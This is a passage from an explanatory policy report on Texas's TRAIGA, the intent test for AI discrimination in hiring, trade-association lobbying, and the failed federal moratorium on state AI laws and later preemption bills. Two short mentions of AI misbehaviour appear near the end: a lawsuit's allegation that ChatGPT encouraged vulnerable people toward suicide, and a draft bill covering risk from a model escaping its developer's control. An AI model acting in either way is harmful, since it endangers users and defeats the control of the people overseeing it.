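The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), which had supported Virginia's bill, blamed the technology lobby. TCAI's *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) describes a backlash in February 2025, after President Trump took office, that led Capriglione to remove many of the bill's most substantial requirements. It names Meta, Google, Amazon and X as companies newly allied with Trump, but cites no letter or meeting in which any of them asked Capriglione for a change. The account is plausible, but the lobby's influence is hard to separate from the shift in Capriglione's own party at the same time.

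Capriglione gave a more general explanation, telling NY1 (2025) that the new bill had been "a delicate balancing act" between innovation and the risks of the technology. The phrase could equally have described HB 1709.

The best evidence of who took part is the Texas Legislature's *Witness List* (2025) for a House hearing on 26 March, by which time the bill had lost its main duties. TechNet, the Texas Association of Business and the Insurance Council of Texas testified "on" the bill, meaning neither for nor against it. The Dallas Regional Chamber registered the same position without speaking. Among free-market groups, the Texas Public Policy Foundation and Cicero Action supported the bill, while Americans for Prosperity opposed it. Texas Policy Research recounts in *National AI Report Raises Concerns About Texas HB 149* that it also urged a vote against the bill unless lawmakers amended it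 substantially, because it could expand the regulatory state. By late March these groups had no common position, whatever they had said about HB 1709.

The list does not record what each witness asked for, but some industries did better in the final act than in the March draft. Capriglione's *H.B. No. 149*, as filed, banned intentional discrimination with no exception for any industry. The final version exempts insurance services already subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination and treats federally insured banks as compliant if they follow banking law. The insurance exemption came after the Insurance Council testified, but the timing alone does not prove that the testimony led to it.

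Lawmakers cut two other provisions after March. One would have let people appeal AI decisions that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights, and get an explanation from the deployer, including a private company. The other would have barred online services from using AI to remove or demote political speech. Platforms had an obvious interest in removing the second, but nothing shows which group, if any, asked for either cut.

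Consumer advocates disagreed about the result. TCAI thought that proving a company had intended its system to cause harm "would be very hard." Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, told The Texas Tribune that he liked the bill's attention to "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios" (*Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry*, 2025).

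### Intent and disparate impact

The hiring tool shows how much the intent test leaves out. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs and the software marks down gaps in employment. It ranks 60 men (30%) and 30 women (15%) high enough for an interview. Nobody at the vendor or the employer wanted this result or has checked for it.

Under a disparate impact test, a case begins with the two rates. The employer would then have to show that penalizing employment gaps served a real need of the job, and would probably lose if it could not. Colorado's 2024 act would also have required the employer to check every year for a difference between the rates.

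Under HB 149, the Texas attorney general must show that someone developed or deployed the tool with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. An email asking the vendor to screen out mothers would be strong evidence. The two interview rates could support a case, but under the act a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. Intent would be harder to prove if an employer discovered the difference and kept the tool because it saved money, since the employer could have known about the effect without wanting it.

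The act also gives companies little reason to check their AI systems for discriminatory effects. Kim Miller of the legislative tracker MultiState wrote, in a post quoted by CIO Dive, that it does not require any party "to actively ensure that AI is not producing discriminatory effects." In Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), lawyers at Sidley Austin contrast the act with New York City's law on hiring tools, which requires no proof of intent and obliges companies to act against discriminatory outcomes.

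A reasonable argument for the intent test is that a company knows what it is trying to do but cannot always predict what a statistical model will do with thousands of résumés. The company can also comply without paying for annual reviews. But hiring software can pick up bias from past data without anyone intending it, and the act does not cover the discrimination that results. Intentional discrimination in hiring was already illegal, so Texas mainly added a way for the attorney general to pursue the vendor as well as the employer, with larger fines.

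The 15% of women in the example have not lost any existing rights. Federal employment law still recognizes disparate impact, so a rejected applicant could sue the employer. She would need the interview rates to do so, and Texas does not require anyone to calculate them.

### Signing and enforcement

The House passed HB 149 by 146 to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In an unusual message attached to the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), he wrote that he was signing because the federal outcome was unclear, and that if Congress barred enforcement he would tell state agencies to protect their federal funding.

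The act took effect on 1 January 2026. Only the attorney general can sue under it, but licensing agencies can add penalties of up to $100,000 after a court finds a violation. Violations that cannot be fixed carry fines of $80,000 to $200,000, the same range as in HB 1709. The text still presumes that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter," even though the rewrite removed that requirement.

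The attorney general's investigative power is stronger than the rest of the act might suggest. Tech Policy Press notes that the attorney general can formally demand information after a single consumer complaint, without reasonable suspicion. The demand can cover a system's training data, performance measures and known limitations. HB 1709 would have made companies prepare much of this information in advance. Under HB 149, they may never have to produce it unless someone complains. It is uncertain whether job applicants can complain, because the complaint system is for "consumers" and the definition excludes people acting in an employment context.

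As of May 2026 the attorney general had brought no case under TRAIGA, according to the Sidley lawyers, and the state had not publicized a standard way to apply for the sandbox. No later case has come to light. Attorney General Ken Paxton has used older laws against technology companies. He settled with the health care company Pieces Technology in 2024 over its claims about the accuracy of its AI, and sued OpenAI on 23 October 2026. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reports that the suit alleges, among other harms, that ChatGPT encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves. TRAIGA prohibits systems intentionally aimed at encouraging suicide, but *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) describes a case under the state's deceptive trade practices laws, and neither account mentions TRAIGA.

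Paxton's successor may use the act differently. Texas elected a new attorney general and a new governor in November 2026, and both have pledged more industry regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. The new attorney general will still have to prove intent unless the legislature, whose next regular session is in 2027, changes the test.

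## How the trade associations worked together, and the attempt to stop state laws in Congress

TechNet filed remarks on Virginia's bill in January 2025 and testified on the Texas bill in March. In May it asked Congress to stop all states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed Virginia's bill, made the same request to the Senate in June. The letters these and other groups sent to Congress are the best evidence of how much they acted together.

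### Shared members, state offices and standing policies

Large technology companies often belong to several trade associations, so one company can press the same point through each. Shared membership makes coordination easy, but it doesn't prove that it happened. No known document shows a company telling several associations what to say about these bills.

National associations also keep staff near state legislatures. TechNet's letterhead lists offices in seven state capitals, including Denver and Austin (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Documents for the Record*, 2025). Colleagues who follow similar bills in several states will naturally raise the same objections in each.

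TechNet sets out some of those objections in its policy agenda before a bill is written. In the January 2026 agenda, it opposes private lawsuits, considers mandatory independent audits premature, and calls new anti-discrimination duties "unnecessarily duplicative" because civil rights laws already apply to AI. It also wants a legal presumption that a company used reasonable care if it complied with the relevant law. Colorado's 2024 act and Virginia's HB 2094 both included such a presumption, and neither gave individuals a new right to sue. But the agenda is newer than both texts, so it doesn't prove that TechNet got those provisions into them.

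The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) reused material from its January letter on HB 2094 in its June letter to the Senate. In both, it warned of a "growing patchwork" of state laws, cited a forecast that AI would add $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and cited a survey about small businesses that avoided AI for fear of legal trouble. In January the Chamber asked Virginia to take more time and agreed that guardrails were necessary where existing law had gaps, but by June it wanted states to stop enforcing AI-specific rules for a decade.

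Separate associations also compared the state bills to EU regulation. In Virginia, NetChoice and R Street said the bill followed the European Union's approach. In letters to Congress, TechNet called a California bill "EU-style", and Engine, which represents startups, said states were adopting parts of "the costly EU approach." They may have borrowed the comparison from each other, but any opponent of these bills could have thought of the EU's AI Act independently.

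### One draft, several states

Stronger evidence comes from letters that business groups sent to their own states' members of Congress in May 2025. Republicans on the committee entered them in the record of a 21 May hearing.

The letters from Maine, Nebraska and Pennsylvania are almost identical apart from the name of the state. The Retail Association of Maine signed one, three Nebraska chambers of commerce signed another, and the Pittsburgh Technology Council signed the third. The Maryland Tech Council and two other groups rearranged the same sentences and added a paragraph about federal job cuts and the state's credit rating. The Arizona Technology Council's letter is a softer version. All five contain the claim that their state "has enormous opportunity to leverage AI to compete in the global marketplace."

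Eleven Colorado groups, including the Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, sent a letter that closes with the same sentence as the other five letters. Three New York groups wrote mostly in their own words, but their letter shares an odd phrase with the others about modernizing "government infrastructure to bring it into the AI age."

These groups almost certainly worked from a common draft, but it is unclear who wrote it. Technology councils signed several of the letters, so their federation, the Technology Councils of North America (TECNA), might have written it. But retailers and chambers of commerce also signed, and the national associations had just as much reason to circulate a draft.

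The signers did adapt it. The groups in Maine, Maryland, Nebraska and Pittsburgh asked for national rules that would preempt state laws. The Arizona council asked for a national framework but left out preemption, and noted that Arizona had taken "only limited legislative action." None of the five letters mentions the ten-year moratorium Congress was then considering.

The Maryland Tech Council had also taken a milder line with its own legislature. In its *Artificial Intelligence Policy Statement*, the council accepted that society had to guard against bias and "disproportionate impact on marginalized communities." It asked Maryland to keep its definitions consistent with those of other states, which would reduce the patchwork of state laws without action by Congress.

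### TECNA's endorsement and NVTC's position

TECNA, which represents about 60 regional associations that support over 22,000 technology businesses, endorsed the ten-year moratorium. It urged Congress to use that time to pass a comprehensive federal law that would preempt state rules.

NVTC probably belonged to TECNA, at least in 2022. On its website, NVTC displays an award that TECNA gave it that year for member services, and says TECNA recognized it among more than 60 technology councils. No membership list has turned up to confirm this or show whether NVTC was a member in 2025.

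Membership in TECNA would not show that NVTC supported the moratorium. TECNA's statement does not name the councils that approved it, and a federation can take a position that some members dislike or never discussed. TECNA's *Technology Councils of North America Announces New Board and Executive Committee Members* lists a chair, vice chairs, a secretary and a treasurer, all from other councils.

NVTC and TECNA also did not sign the joint letter supporting the moratorium that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent to Senate leaders on 9 June. Business groups from 44 states did. They included the Virginia Chamber of Commerce, the Hampton Roads chamber, and two chambers from NVTC's region, Loudoun County and Central Fairfax. CBIA, a Connecticut business association, and the Denver Metro Chamber also signed. These groups openly coordinated on the federal proposal, but the letter does not show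 that they had worked together on any state's bill.

Supporters of preemption also wanted different things. In R Street's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, groups asked Congress for a "targeted" approach that would temporarily displace only certain state laws. Industry positions had also differed in the states, where BSA praised the focus of Virginia's bill and Verizon supported the amended version.

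### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans put the moratorium into the 2025 budget bill, and the Energy and Commerce Committee approved its part of the bill on 14 May. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy, general laws that treated AI like comparable technology and, in the version the House passed, laws with criminal penalties.

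This would have blocked, until 2035, every duty that Colorado's 2024 act placed on vendors of software that ranks job applicants and on the employers that use it. Texas would probably have lost HB 149's ban on intentional discrimination too, because that law is specific to AI. A rejected applicant could probably still have sued under an ordinary civil rights law, since those laws apply whether a person or a program does the ranking.

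The House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. The Senate could pass it with a simple majority, but under the Byrd Rule senators can have a provision removed from such a bill if the provision does not directly concern the federal budget. NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, pointed out that a ban on state AI laws was not a budget measure.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, got around the problem by making the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. A state could keep enforcing its AI laws if it gave up the funds. A later draft tied the condition to $500 million in new funding, but opponents feared that it could still apply to the much larger existing program. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) wrote to Senate leaders on 24 June to defend the moratorium's full ten-year term.

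Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed at the end of June on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for child safety and artists' rights. More than 130 organizations objected that it still threatened those protections, and Blackburn withdrew her support. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), House members later described the vote as overwhelming and bipartisan. It was both, but the margin overstates how much senators disliked the idea, since even Cruz voted to remove the provision once he had lost.

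### The patchwork argument and the replies

Supporters of the moratorium argued that companies sell AI products nationally and cannot reasonably follow a different set of rules in each state. They said small firms would suffer most because they have no compliance departments. Engine told the committee that startups pay $15,000 to $60,000 each time a state adds or changes a privacy law, while a seed-stage startup has about $50,000 a month to spend. Several associations of small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses argued similarly in a joint letter published by the U.S. Black Chambers (2025).

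Colorado's 2024 act, Virginia's bill and the first Texas bill each set a different threshold for when the law would cover a ranking tool, so a vendor selling in all three states would have needed three legal analyses of one product.

But the associations exaggerated how far this had gone. TechNet counted over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, while a group of startup founders told the same committee that there were more than 600. Both figures count introduced bills, and legislatures reject most bills. Richards, a policy director at the U.S. Chamber, nonetheless cited the thousand bills as evidence of a "current patchwork of differing state laws" (2025). In spring 2025 only Colorado had a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, and it had not taken effect. Drafters in Colorado and Virginia had also reduced duplicate work by letting companies reuse assessments done under comparable laws.

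New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, replied that states needed room to try different approaches and that Congress could learn from the results. He and 39 other attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to reject the moratorium. He also warned that the moratorium might make civil rights law harder to enforce against biased software. The exception for general laws addresses part of that concern, though companies would probably have disputed its scope in court.

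Civil rights and consumer groups called the provision's scope "sweeping" in *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter published by the National Consumer Law Center. Road safety campaigners wrote that the ban would also cover state rules on self-driving cars, for which there were no minimum federal safety standards. Democrats on the committee entered into the record letters from several groups of state officials, including the Virginia General Assembly's technology and innovation caucus.

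The moratorium would have affected consequential decisions such as tenant screening. Two national apartment associations and a real estate technology group supported it and told the committee that they used AI to screen tenants. They argued that AI appeared less biased than people. That may be true of some tools, but the moratorium would have stopped states from requiring landlords to check their tools for bias.

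The biggest weakness in the patchwork argument was that the moratorium contained no national standard to replace the state rules. TechNet and the Chamber said the pause would give Congress time to write one. Uniform rules would solve the problem they described, but Congress could have let the ten years pass without agreeing on any. The near-identical state letters avoided this problem because they included a request for national rules.

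### Federal preemption after the vote

As of December 2026 Congress has not enacted a general preemption of state AI laws. The main attempts since 2025 stand as follows:

| Measure | Effect on state AI laws | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years, with exceptions | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and funding pressure | Signed; directs federal agencies only |
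| White House framework, March 2026 | Preemption of laws that interfere with federal objectives | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | No laws targeting model development for three years | Discussion draft, partly reworked into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Narrower preemption than the June draft | Introduced in the House |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws | Draft |
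| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Overrides some state AI laws | Company proposal, under revision |

Opponents had hardened their position soon after the Senate vote. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a coalition told President Trump in July that there was "no acceptable version of an AI moratorium." Supporters tried again in November to pass preemption, this time in the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out.

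In his executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to review those laws. Commerce could also withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). Cruz had tried to use the same threat in the Senate. Two other agencies were to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and explain how consumer protection law applies to those models.

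The order did not override any state laws, as the law firm O'Melveny's *White House Executive Order Aims to Set National AI Policy* (2025) explained, though some news reports described it as a ban on them.

The order singled out Colorado's law, as the Colorado General Assembly's staff memo *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence* noted. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) quoted Trump's claim that the act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. Trump left out the word "unlawful," which limited the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination, and assumed that the original results were true. If a vendor stops marking applicants down for gaps in employment, its ranking changes, but the new ranking is less accurate only if those gaps predicted poor work.

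Colorado's leaders were lukewarm about the act. Attorney General Weiser objected to the threat to the state's funding but conceded that the law could be improved, according to KUNC's *Trump cites Colorado in new executive order* (2025). Governor Polis had at first supported a federal moratorium, as Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported. The state still went ahead with its law after Trump's executive order, until the lawsuit and the rewrite of spring 2026.

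In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework with recommendations on preempting state laws, child safety, copyright and data center power costs. Virginia's two Democratic senators were cautious. In a news release quoted by Cardinal News, Mark Warner said that the framework "lacks significant substance" and would limit what states could do. Tim Kaine said in a statement that any national standard needed support from both parties.

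The House bills that followed were mainly about the most powerful AI models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June with four colleagues, including Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, according to Roll Call (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported that the draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. A rule requiring employers to tell applicants about a ranking tool would probably have survived, because it concerns the use of AI, not its development. Colorado's documentation duties for vendors are harder to classify.

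Trahan and Obernolte narrowed the preemption before introducing the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. ARI, another advocacy group, still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supports the bill, praised it in the same announcement as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork," so members of both parties were by then using the associations' phrase.

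Senate negotiators worked on a separate text. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered Congress its own draft AI safety bill, and Politico published the text on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, so the blocking power would not apply to a biased hiring tool.

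Critics who wanted stricter regulation attacked the draft. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices and that the text did not include everything Anthropic wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Anthropic also said that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).
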